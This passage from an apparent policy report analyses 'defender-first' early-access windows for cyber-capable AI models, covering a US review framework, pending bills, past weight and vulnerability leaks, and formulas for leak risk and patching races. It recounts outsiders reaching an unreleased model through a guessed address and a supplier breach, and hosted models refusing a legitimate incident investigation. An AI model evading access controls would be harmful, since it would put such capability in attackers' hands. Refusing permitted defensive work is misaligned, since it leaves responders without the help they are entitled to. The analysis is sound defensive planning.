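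A developer can also decline to take part. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorize a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or publishing a model. In July the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned Congress that a voluntary scheme could miss models if major developers stayed out or if officials defined covered models too narrowly. It also noted that agencies could use the review to look for offensive as well as defensive uses, which gives the government a reason to want early access besides protecting institutions such as hospitals.

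Another part of the order is closer to a defender-first window. It gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) until July 2 to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". Anthropic's criterion for Project Glasswing tended to leave out these organizations. The order also set up a federal clearinghouse for software flaws. But it provided no new money, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear how the government would pay for the extra services.

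### A framework for closed models

The White House finished the framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. On August 4, officials went over the final version with staff from a larger group of companies. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders know about it mainly from people who attended or heard about those meetings.

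According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework covers a model only if it is closed-source, has "state-of-the-art" abilities and poses a risk to national security. The framework doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. It excludes open models and states that nothing in it should restrict them once they are released. Three people familiar with the policy separately told Politico that open models are excluded (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as covering open-weight models made by US companies.

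The framework seems to have introduced the exclusion. The order refers to AI models in general and bases the threshold on their cyber abilities. Officials could have invited open-weight developers to take part without changing the order.

As a result, the US scheme gives defenders early access to the models whose release is easiest to correct, but not to models that nobody can recall, for which they most need a head start.

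Officials might treat a model in a defender-first window as closed until publication, because its weights are still private, and accept it for review. They might also treat it as open from the start, because the developer has announced that it will publish the weights. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) found that even companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model. A US developer planning a window should ask whether its model is eligible before it announces any dates.

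Some of the reported terms would suit an early-access window for defenders. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them. The framework also limits access by employees, whom Nolan takes to be the developer's own staff. Officials encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release. Partners also need a nearly finished model, since a team that prepares with an early version may miss flaws that the finished model can find.

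### Arguments over the exclusion

Without the framework's text, outsiders can only infer why officials left open models out. One likely reason is that open models were weaker. Dahlkamp and colleagues wrote in August that they did not yet match the top US models, and the summer's tests of Kimi K3 supported this. By December this reason was less convincing, because Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three of AISI's simulated networks. Closed models had improved by then, so K3.1 Pro might still have fallen short of "state-of-the-art". But a hospital's old equipment does not become harder to attack when a new closed model raises that standard.

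Competition with China is another. Dahlkamp and colleagues describe an administration trying to contain security risks without rules so heavy that the United States loses the AI race. If American open-weight developers had to wait for a review and Chinese ones didn't, users might download the Chinese models instead. Nolan adds that fewer regulatory obstacles could help companies that are trying to catch up with the leaders. This would be a good argument against a compulsory review, but it is much weaker against a voluntary one, because an open-weight developer who found the process too slow could decline. The exclusion spares such developers little except the pressure to volunteer, and it may deprive them of the government's help.

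Nvidia, which makes money from open models by selling chips, had staff at the August meetings. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump and the commerce secretary the week before, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. These meetings show that Nvidia had access to the decision-makers, but not that it asked for the exclusion or obtained it.

The framework leaves out the open models that Washington worries about most, those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Critics object to this a little unfairly, since a Chinese company was never likely to give the NSA an unreleased model. The exclusion matters more for US companies that might want to take part. Thinking Machines, for example, has proposed early access for defenders but admits that it doesn't yet know how to judge whether the outside world is ready for a model. An agency with a classified hacking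 test and contacts in every critical sector could help it make that judgment.

Some open-source developers also expect the exclusion to hurt their business. They told Nolan that customers may come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

### Secret rules and uncertain allies

Smaller developers complain as much about the secrecy as about the exclusion. In a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, more than 25 organizations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) summarizes their argument that secrecy entrenches the biggest labs, because officials showed the rules to selected companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source ones. A developer that hasn't seen the rules can't tell whether its next model will need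 a review, so it can't plan a release date around one. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the test secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to score just below the threshold, and attackers would learn which abilities worry the agencies. Neither concern applies to the rules for choosing partners or the length of their access. The order doesn't classify the framework, but a White House official told Axios that this was no reason to "broadcast" it to everyone. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the result a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who wants more oversight than Thierer does, argued that it belonged in a civilian agency where people could question it.

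Allied governments are in much the same position as the small developers. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment, and the United Kingdom did not respond.

Whether allied defenders get early access matters more for open weights than for hosted models, because publication gives attackers in every country the model on the same day. If all the recipients are American, hospitals abroad still benefit when Microsoft patches Windows, but nobody will have used the model to search the hospitals' own networks for vulnerabilities. Allies also saw how quickly they can lose access when the June directive against Anthropic made no exception for people in friendly countries. An allied government that wants early access for its defenders would be safer with its own agreement with the developer, though an American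 developer would still have to obey a US order.

### Cryptographic flaws as a test of private cooperation

Governments and AI companies can handle dangerous findings together. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. They wrote in their "Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography" (December 2026) that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards so their models would not help people develop new attacks.

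The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and wanted further work limited to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a New York Times report described by Digg ("NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports," December 2026). The companies did not announce a pause in their statement. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the NSA also urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptographic standards.

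This kind of secrecy is possible because the companies control both the findings and the models. If a model with the same ability had been available for download, anyone with enough computing power could have looked for the same weaknesses. Even now, the secret may not last. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in "In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less" (December 2026), supports careful disclosure but argues that no one can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. The banks and browser makers that must replace weak cryptography also need enough detail to identify it, so the companies will have to share their findings with more people at some point.

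### What has changed since August

On September 29, six companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. An executive order that day made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, according to Compton (2026) in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. Trump soon announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, to be led by the director of national intelligence, with the vice president and treasury secretary as members, Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. The task force started work in October and told AI labs to report incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

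The six companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they have until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, and that they set January dates for control standards and board reviews. An auditor might stop a company from releasing a model carelessly, but audits and board reviews don't give a utility's security team access to a model.

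Congress could go further. By December 4, it was considering three serious bills on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

| Bill | Who would test models | Main power over release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent organizations | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
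| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | A developer needs approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block release |

Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, the "voluntary" review is harder to refuse than the order's text suggests.

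Their comparison of the three bills mentions no defender-first step for open weights. A regulator could perhaps create one by allowing publication only after certain defenders had used the model for a set time. It could make this a condition of approval under the MONITOR Act, or a condition for not blocking the release under the other two bills. But blocking a release only gives defenders more time. Unless someone also gives them the model, they have little more to prepare with than before.

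The bills also differ in how well they fit open weights. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23, varied developers' duties by size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Varying paperwork by size makes sense, but a small company's published weights are as hard to recall as a large one's. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. This seems aimed at models that act on their own. It is less clear how it would apply to a developer when a criminal deliberately misuses a downloaded copy of its model.

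The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with formal backing from both parties. Its sponsors released an outline on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The commerce secretary could almost immediately begin issuing emergency orders to halt a model, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. By comparison, Moonshot took little more than three months to go from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro. Any bill that fails to pass before the current Congress ends in early January would also have to start again in the next one.

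### Rules that stop at the border

Even a strong US law would not cover the companies whose open models currently matter most. A US regulator could order Thinking Machines to wait, but not Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai. It could forbid American companies to host or use a Chinese model, but that would do little to stop a criminal who had already downloaded it. If a Chinese company published an equivalent model during an American defender-first window, attackers could use that model instead, and the window would no longer serve its purpose.

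China reviews some AI before the public can use it. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023, require a security assessment for services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. The assessment checks what a chatbot tells the Chinese public and gives defenders no head start. Moonshot's launches this year began with hosted access for everyone and also show no sign of a head start for defenders. Chinese agencies may have seen the models earlier in private, as the NSA can under the American framework.

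The US government can still give its defenders some time to prepare for Chinese models, because the best closed models are American and, by AISI's estimate, four to seven months ahead of open ones in hacking. If CISA got those closed models to rural hospitals and local utilities soon after release, as the June order allows, these defenders could look for weaknesses in their systems before an open model of similar strength arrived. This wouldn't require any Chinese company's agreement. But the head start would last only as long as the American lead, so a hospital that got access in the fifth month might have no time left to use it.

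## Choosing the form of access and preventing leaks

Because the US framework leaves out open models, an open-weight developer will probably have to run a defender-first window itself. Once it has chosen recipients, it must decide whether they use the model on the developer's servers or get their own copies. Some defenders can do more with their own copy, but nobody can recall a leaked copy.

Three things can leak. If the weights leak, whoever has them can run the model indefinitely. If access leaks, an outsider can use the model until someone shuts them out. If the recipients' list of unfixed flaws leaks, attackers can exploit those flaws without using the model.

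### Three forms of access

With hosted access, recipients can search code for flaws, write patches and, if the developer allows it, fine-tune the model on its servers. But they have to send their code and records to another company, and the model may refuse some of their requests. A power company can't use a hosted model inside a control network that has no internet connection.

For a private cloud copy, the developer installs the model in a part of a cloud provider's data center reserved for one recipient. The recipient's staff can use the model there but can't download it. This could suit a bank that isn't allowed to send customer records to an AI company. The developer can still shut the copy down but may see less of what the recipient does with it. Each installation is also another place from which someone could steal the weights.

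A recipient with the weights can run the model offline, train it not to refuse, and keep using it if the developer's service fails. When Anthropic turned off Mythos 5 in June, a local copy would have kept running, although the government's order might still have barred some employees from using it. But many recipients couldn't run the model themselves. A small hospital, for example, is unlikely to own the 64 specialized processors that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3.

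| Form of access | What defenders can do | What can escape | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, with logging | Search code and write fixes, within the developer's limits | Access and findings | It can end access but can't recall findings |
| Private cloud copy | The same, while keeping sensitive data in their own cloud area | Access, findings and, after a break-in, the weights | It can end access but can't recall findings or stolen weights |
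| Weights handed over | Run and modify the model anywhere, including offline | Weights and findings | No |

Hosted access doesn't fully prevent distillation, but training a copy takes many requests, which the developer might notice in its logs.

### When a local copy helped

Defenders sometimes need a model on their own machines, as Hugging Face found when it responded to the July 2026 intrusion. Its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged the break-in. Hosted models then refused to analyze the attack records, so the security team ran GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure.

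According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the hosted models' safeguards couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. With GLM-5.2, the team reconstructed the timeline, identified the login credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attack data nor the credentials left the company's systems.

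Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and vet a model they can run themselves before they need it. It adds that the advice is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

This was one company's experience, and Commey notes that nobody ran a comparable investigation with a different model, so it is unclear how much of the speed was due to GLM-5.2. Commey suggests two ways for operators of critical infrastructure to prepare for such refusals. They could keep a vetted model, public or not, on their own systems. Or a provider could offer an emergency mode for identified responders, limited to one case and an isolated workspace, with tamper-evident logs that someone reviews afterwards.

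Hugging Face's copy of GLM-5.2 created no new leak risk because the model was already public, but a local copy of an unpublished model would. Most recipients could get much of the benefit of a local copy by using the new model through hosted access and keeping an older open model for material that must stay on their own systems. A developer should share the new model's weights only if the older model is too weak for the local work and the work can't wait until publication. Few recipients are likely to meet both conditions.

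### How LLaMA and a Mistral model escaped

In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of LLaMA, a family of four language models, to researchers it approved case by case. In March, someone posted a download link on the anonymous message board 4chan, and copies spread through file-sharing networks. Someone also proposed adding the link to Meta's code page, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*.

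Meta stood by its release strategy. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the model was now in "the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the public but available to any malicious person who looked for it. If weights leaked during a defender-first window, malicious people could likewise get the model, while a law-abiding hospital might not be willing to run stolen files.

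In June 2023, two US senators asked Meta how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them and whether it had considered hosted access instead. Their letter, published by Senator Josh Hawley's office in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), called Meta's protections "seemingly minimal". The letter attributed fairly minor misuse to LLaMA, such as automated conversations on the dating app Tinder, but LLaMA was far weaker than any model that would justify a defender-first window today.

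A model from the French company Mistral leaked through a customer. Around January 28, 2024, an anonymous user posted the weights of a strong, unfamiliar model on Hugging Face. VentureBeat reported that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". The files were a compressed, watermarked version of an older model that Mistral had shared with a few customers. Mensch didn't ask for their removal, but left a comment suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution".

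Mistral could joke about the leak because the model was old and the company was already working on better ones. A leak would be more serious for a developer holding back a strong hacking model. Mistral had only a few customers to watch, and one employee still leaked the model.

### Outsiders using Mythos Preview

Anthropic kept the weights of Mythos Preview on hosted services, but Bloomberg reported on April 21, 2026, that a small group of outsiders had been using the model since April 7, the day Anthropic announced it. The group provided screenshots and a live demonstration.

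The group shared information about unreleased AI models in a private online channel. The Next Web reported that the group apparently guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic used for other models. Fortune (2026) reported that one member was a contractor for Anthropic, and that the group also used information hackers had earlier obtained from Mercor, a company that helps train AI models.

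Bloomberg's source said the group had not used the model for hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had seen no sign that the activity went beyond those systems, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Bloomberg reported that the group still had access two weeks after the announcement, about a sixth of a 90-day window.

Anthropic had chosen about 50 organizations for the program, but the group reportedly got in through one of Anthropic's suppliers, so stricter vetting of the recipients would not have kept the group out. A developer should therefore apply the same security rules to its contractors and hosting companies as to the defenders it admits. Anthropic could cut off the group's access once it found the route, which Meta could not do to people who had downloaded LLaMA.

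### When early warnings reach attackers

The longest record of leaked findings comes from the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP). Since 2008, Microsoft has used it to tell security companies about flaws before releasing the patches, so their products can block attacks sooner. Before then, criminals and security researchers waited for the monthly patches and raced to work out what Microsoft had fixed. MAPP had 81 members in 2021, according to TechCentral, and around 100 in 2025, according to The Wire China (2025).

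#### The 2012 leak

On March 15, 2012, two days after patching a serious Windows flaw, Microsoft learned that code for crashing unpatched machines was public. Details in the code appeared to match information the company had given MAPP members. Microsoft (2012) urged customers to install the patch as soon as possible and offered a temporary fix to those who needed time to test the patch first. In May, *MAPP Update* (Wee, 2012) announced that the Chinese security company Hangzhou DPTech had broken its confidentiality agreement and that Microsoft had removed it from the program.

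#### The suspected leaks of 2021 and 2025

Microsoft has not publicly established that a member caused either of the later attacks. In 2021, it told its top tier of members about a critical flaw in Exchange, its email server software, around February 18. A notice to some members, which SecurityWeek dates to February 23, included proof-of-concept code showing how to exploit the flaw. Microsoft released the patch on March 2. Attackers compromised more than 60,000 email systems, many of them on the last weekend in February. The investigation focused on at least two Chinese companies.

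In 2025, the flaws were in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Microsoft notified members on June 24, July 3 and July 7, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. ProPublica reported that attackers were exploiting the flaws by July 7, a day before the patch. They broke into more than 400 organizations, including the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons.

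Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro thought the most likely explanation was that someone in MAPP had used the information. The timing fits this explanation, but attackers could also have found the flaws independently. A Microsoft spokesperson said there were "multiple working theories".

Microsoft then limited what it shared with members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government. Those members now get a general description when the patch comes out, without proof-of-concept code. A 2021 Chinese law requires companies to report flaws to a ministry within 48 hours, according to Claims Journal (2025). A recipient may thus legally have to pass on what it knows. An AI developer should ask every applicant which governments could demand its findings.

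#### Spectre and Meltdown

The embargo on Spectre and Meltdown ended early, although no recipient is known to have deliberately leaked the secret. Researchers reported the processor flaws in June 2017, and the companies planned to announce them on January 9, 2018. Outsiders noticed that operating-system developers were preparing patches for what looked like a critical processor flaw, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*. Google disclosed the flaws on January 3, six days early, in *Today's CPU vulnerability* (2018). It said that press reports and growing speculation had raised the risk of attacks.

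An engineer told All About Circuits that many teams were still testing their fixes. The companies had told FreeBSD's developers only in late December, and the developers couldn't estimate when their patches would be ready, according to Packet Storm's *Lawmakers Not Happy Chip Flaws Were Kept From Industry*. Even CERT/CC learned of the flaws from the public announcement.

One of the first fixes stopped certain computers from starting, and another let any user take complete control of some Windows machines. In *Written Testimony of Art Manion*, submitted to a Senate committee on behalf of CERT/CC, Manion (2018) blamed these problems partly on the complexity of the flaws and partly, in some cases, on a lack of preparation time.

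Security fixes could end a defender-first window early, even if everyone keeps quiet. If fifty large organizations suddenly release many fixes for the same kind of software, attackers can guess where to look. Open-source maintainers are especially exposed because they work in public.

### How the risk grows with each recipient

Small leak risks add up quickly across recipients and years. Suppose each recipient has the same annual chance p of causing a leak, and leaks are independent of one another. With N recipients and a window of T years, the chance of no leak is (1 − p)^(N × T). The table assumes that p is 0.5%.

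| Recipients | Chance of no leak in three months | Chance of no leak in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98% | 95% |
| 50 | 94% | 88% |
| 200 | 78% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 29% | 8% |

Glasswing grew from about 50 to about 200 organizations, which under this assumption would lower the six-month figure from 88% to 61%.

The 0.5% is an assumption, and nobody has measured the real rate. With 200 recipients over six months, the chance of no leak is 90% if the rate is 0.1% a year and 13% if it is 2%.

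Microsoft's program provides a rough check. If it had 80 to 100 members throughout the 17 years to 2025, that makes 1,360 to 1,700 member-years. The one established leak then gives a rate of 0.06% to 0.07% per member per year, and including the two suspected leaks raises it to about 0.2%. Both rates are below 0.5%, but they count only leaks that became public. Manion knew of only "a few leaks" by organizations that CERT/CC had notified in 30 years and tens of thousands of cases.

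LLaMA's weights, by contrast, leaked within days. People who collect AI models or believe in openness may be more tempted to share a powerful model than a technical description of a Windows flaw. A developer should therefore estimate the risk using several leak rates, with separate ones for weights, access and findings. A recipient with hosted access has little chance of leaking the weights but could still leak a password or a list of flaws.

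The recipients' risks aren't independent either, because many of them use the same cloud companies, contractors and login software. If the 0.5% already includes break-ins at shared suppliers, some leaks will happen together, so the chance of no leaks is higher than the table shows, but a single break-in could expose dozens of recipients. If the developer left suppliers out, which is easy to do, the table is too optimistic. A calculation that counted only the invited organizations would have left out the route into Mythos Preview.

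### Which safeguards help

#### Staged admission

Admitting some recipients later can reduce the risk of a leak without turning anyone away. Suppose 50 organizations get access for six months and another 150 join for the last two. At the same assumed rate, the chance of no leak rises from 61% to 78%, because total exposure falls from 100 recipient-years to 50.

But groups that are told later have less time to prepare. Manion recommends an order much like the Linux one, sometimes with major service providers and operators of critical infrastructure as a last group. If that group hears very late, an early leak can leave it with no warning. Microsoft had a program that told governments about flaws five days before publication. Spectre and Meltdown became public six days earlier than planned, so a five-day warning would have come a day after the disclosure.

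Manion would have told more people about Spectre and Meltdown, accepting a higher risk of a leak. He also argued that embargoes involving more parties need to be shorter. That limit favors starting a defender-first window with a small group. But operators that have to search their own systems can't wait for other people's fixes and should join early.

#### Separate handling of findings

Nobody should be able to steal every finding at once. Recipients should report each flaw directly to whoever can fix it, and share proof-of-concept code only with people who need it. Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 flaws, and a single list of those still unfixed would be worth more to many attackers than access to the model.

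The developer's logs can become a list of the flaws that recipients find, because they contain the recipients' requests and the model's answers. Deleting the logs would protect the findings but make misuse harder to detect. A better compromise is to keep each recipient's logs in storage that the recipient controls, as Anthropic plans to do for some customers. The developer can still run automated checks for misuse without collecting everyone's flaws in one place.

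#### Logging

Logging helps only if someone acts on it. The group using Mythos Preview reportedly had access for at least two weeks. A developer could look for logins from unfamiliar places, accounts active at odd hours and unusually many requests, but it also needs someone on duty to respond. After its July intrusion, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

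#### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden mark that identifies a copy. TechCentral reported that Microsoft has put marks in code it shares so that it could trace a leak. A developer could mark each recipient's weights or documents differently. This may deter a careless employee who expects to be caught, but Mistral's watermarked model still leaked. A watermark also can't show whether the recipient leaked its copy or a thief took it. For hosted access, individual accounts with good logs are more useful.

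#### Limits on individual people

A contract with an organization is weak protection against one of its employees or contractors. The Mistral leak came from a customer's employee, and the Mythos Preview group reportedly included a contractor. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, Executive Order 14409 makes the government's early access conditional on protection against "insider-risk", among other things. A developer should ask the same of its recipients. Each recipient could give the developer a short list of named users, who would log in with individual accounts and lose access when they change jobs.

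### What to do after a leak

The developer should write its plan for responding to a leak before the early-access window opens, and name one person, with a deputy, who can act on it at any hour. The right response depends on what has leaked.

#### If the weights are public

The developer should first check that the files are genuine and work properly, since a leaked copy may be damaged or much weaker than the original. If they work and are spreading, it should warn recipients and software maintainers the same day. It should also open hosted access to any defender who passes a basic identity check, so that law-abiding organizations aren't the only ones without the model. It can ask websites to remove the files, though this will only slow their spread.

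If the weights leak, the developer shouldn't automatically publish the official version that day. If the model needs expensive hardware, many criminals will depend on a hosting company to run it, and reputable hosts are more likely to offer an official release than stolen files. A few more days could also let maintainers ship patches that are almost finished. But once capable attackers can easily get and run the leaked copy, further delay mostly hurts defenders, and the developer should publish.

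A promise to publish immediately after any leak would also give people a reason to cause one. An employee who wanted the model to be open could end the early-access period by posting a single file. The plan should therefore let the developer assess how far the weights have spread and who can use them before deciding whether to publish.

#### If a thief has the weights but hasn't shared them

In this case the developer shouldn't publish, because that would give the model to every other attacker too. It should tell the government and the recipients, who can then start with the systems this attacker is most likely to target. It should also prepare for the thief to sell or post the files, in which case it should respond as it would to a public leak.

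#### If an outsider gets access

The developer should close the route the intruder used, replace the affected logins and, if it can, keep the service running for everyone else. Then it should read the logs to find out what the intruder did. If the intruder found new flaws, the developer should warn the maintainers as it would after a leak of findings. If the intruder collected a huge number of answers, someone may be using them to train a copy of the model.

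The developer can still end the outsider's access, so none of this is a reason to publish the weights. If the developer has to shut the service down for a week to fix the problem, it should extend the early-access window by at least a week.

#### If unfixed flaws leak

If details of the flaws leak, the developer may have to help publish a warning about them quickly, but it should not rush to publish the model. If the details are already public or attackers are using them, the software's maintainer should announce the problem at once, with a patch or a temporary way to reduce the danger. Google did this in January 2018, when it judged that speculation had made further secrecy too risky. If a leak is only suspected, the maintainer should hurry the fix and keep the details private, because an announcement could reveal a flaw that attackers don't yet know about.

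A leak of findings is usually a reason to publish the weights later than planned. Maintainers will be busy with emergency repairs, and rushed fixes can themselves do damage, as happened with Spectre and Meltdown. Publishing the weights that same week would give attackers a tool for finding more flaws and make the maintainers' job much harder.

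## Setting the length of the window

A longer window gives recipients more time to put protection in place, but it also gives attackers more time to find a substitute, leaves more time for the model to leak, and keeps defenders outside the program waiting. By Commey's rule, recipients must have protection in place before the developer publishes the weights, on a date it chooses, and before attackers obtain a substitute, on a date the developer can only estimate.

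A hospital that installs its patches a week after the weights are published is better off than one that never installs them, but it is unprotected when attackers get the capability, a gap the delay was meant to prevent.

### The chance of finishing in time

Three quantities determine the chance of meeting both deadlines:

- **m** is the deployment rate, so recipients need 1/m years on average to turn access into working protection.
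- **s** is the attackers' substitution rate, so they wait 1/s years on average for a substitute.
- **t** is the length of the window in years.

Commey assumes that both waits follow exponential distributions and are independent. The likelihood that recipients finish at a particular moment, u years into the window, is then m × e^(−mu). The chance that attackers still have no substitute at that moment is e^(−su). Multiplying the two gives m × e^(−(m+s)u), and adding this up over every moment from the start of the window to its end gives the formula:

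probability = m/(m+s) × (1 − e^(−(m+s)t))

The first part, m/(m+s), is the chance that the recipients finish first. The second part, in brackets, is the chance that at least one side finishes by the end of the window.

Commey's illustrative values are m = 2.5 (an average of 146 days to deploy) and s = 0.95, as in the earlier baseline. For a 90-day window, t is 0.247. The first part is then 2.5/3.45, or 0.725, and the second is 0.573. Multiplying them gives recipients a 42% chance of succeeding.

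The table compares this with a case in which attackers wait only 5.5 months on average, which makes s about 2.18. The 5.5 months is the midpoint of AISI's four-to-seven-month release lag, used here only as an example of faster attackers.

| Length of window | Chance of success, s = 0.95 | Chance of success, s = 2.18 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 7% | 7% |
| 30 days | 18% | 17% |
| 90 days | 42% | 37% |
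| Six months | 60% | 48% |
| One year | 70% | 53% |
| No end | 72% | 53% |

The attackers' speed hardly matters in an 11-day window, because neither side has had time to do much, but it does matter by day 90. By then, the slower attackers have won the race in about 16% of cases, and neither side has finished in 43%. The faster attackers have won in about 32% of cases, and neither side has finished in about 32%. Extra time can help only in the cases where neither side has finished, and with the faster attackers, just 1% of cases are still unfinished after a year.

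### Why faster deployment can be worth more than extra time

The chance of success can't exceed m/(m+s), however long the window lasts. With the faster attackers this ceiling is 53%, because in the other 47% of cases they get a substitute before the recipients finish. In Commey's more extreme example, recipients need two years on average and attackers need three months. A one-year window then succeeds about 11% of the time, and so would an endless one.

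Raising the deployment rate raises the ceiling itself. Suppose a developer with a 90-day window can either double its length or help recipients work twice as fast.

| Change to a 90-day window | s = 0.95 | s = 2.18 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 42% | 37% |
| Twice as long | 59% | 48% |
| Recipients twice as fast | 65% | 58% |

With the faster attackers, doubling the recipients' speed in a 90-day window works better than letting the window run forever. In this formula, doubling the speed always works better than doubling the length, because a longer window gives attackers more time too. Faster work also doesn't make defenders outside the program wait longer.

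To speed up patching, a developer would have to pay people to test patches or favor recipients who already ship fixes quickly. If it can afford either another three months of hosting or a team of engineers, but not both, hiring the engineers may be the better choice.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes one representative deployment, so a 42% chance of success doesn't mean that 42% of hospitals will be safe. The formula also doesn't account for how many defenders the developer admitted. Commey also leaves out fixes that don't work, differences in how fast recipients install them, and leaks by recipients.

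Leaks give attackers another route to the model, so a developer can add them to the attackers' rate. If 200 recipients each had a 0.5% chance per year of leaking the model, they would add about 1 to that rate. With Commey's values, s would rise from 0.95 to 1.95. This would reduce the chance of success more for longer windows. The chance in 90 days would fall from 42% to 37%, and the ceiling from 72% to 56%.

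An exponential wait also lets some recipients finish on the first day. In practice, they have to pass security checks, learn the tool and find something to fix before they can deploy anything. If that takes three weeks, a 90-day window has only 69 useful days, while attackers search for a substitute throughout. This lowers the chance of success from 42% to 33% with the slower attackers, and from 37% to 28% with the faster ones.

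If another company is likely to publish comparable weights on day 120, a 180-day window effectively lasts 120 days, so the developer should use the earlier date as t.

#### How fast real recipients deploy

The deployment rate of 2.5 is an assumption, and early figures from Project Glasswing suggest it may be too high. By May 22, 2026, 45 days after the launch, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of patches for 97 of them, about 6%. A mailing-list message archived by Openwall (2026) quotes these numbers from the company's public dashboard. If Anthropic sent the reports at a steady pace from launch day, the deployment rate was only about 1 per year. At that rate, a 90-day window would succeed 20% of the time against the slower attackers and 17% against the faster ones.

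The true rate could be higher or lower. Many reports may have gone out shortly before May 22, leaving maintainers no time for a fix, but users may not yet have installed the patches that exist. Some of the reports were also wrong, and counting them as unfinished work makes maintainers look slower than they are. About five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixed findings in Anthropic's ledger, spread over 113 projects, and an even larger number of findings that had been withdrawn or were duplicates.

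### A game between developer, defender and attacker

Landolt and colleagues model the work in more detail. Their game has a developer, a defender and an attacker, and runs for 48 seven-day rounds. The developer moves first, choosing how many rounds the defender will have the new model while the attacker has only the previous one. The developer can also release the new model to both at once, or to neither.

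The defender and attacker then race over the same flaws, and each can attempt one step on one flaw per round. The defender finds a flaw, then writes, tests and ships a patch, which users install gradually. The attacker either finds a flaw and builds an exploit for it, or builds an exploit from a patch that has already shipped. The attacker can then use that exploit in every later round.

In each round, most steps succeed with a probability that depends on the model used by the side attempting them. An attack on a flaw that nobody has patched causes one unit of damage per round, and the damage shrinks as users install the patch. Landolt and colleagues based the installation speed on the software industry's average of about 63 days to fix a flaw. That is nine rounds, so about 11% of machines get the patch in each round after it ships.

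Solving the game means working backwards from the last round and calculating each side's best move in every possible situation. This gives the expected damage for each window length. The developer then picks the length with the best result after subtracting a penalty for each round of delay.

#### How early access changes the race

For each step, the paper estimates how likely a given model is to succeed in one round. With Mythos Preview, the chance of finding a flaw is 31% per round, so finding one takes 3.2 rounds on average. Adding up the average times for each step shows the effect of early access.

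| Who | Model | Average time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Defender, to ship a patch | Mythos Preview | 10.2 rounds, or 71 days |
| Attacker, to build an exploit | Mythos Preview | 7.1 rounds, or 49 days |
| Attacker, to build an exploit | Opus 4.6, the previous model | 11.7 rounds, or 82 days |

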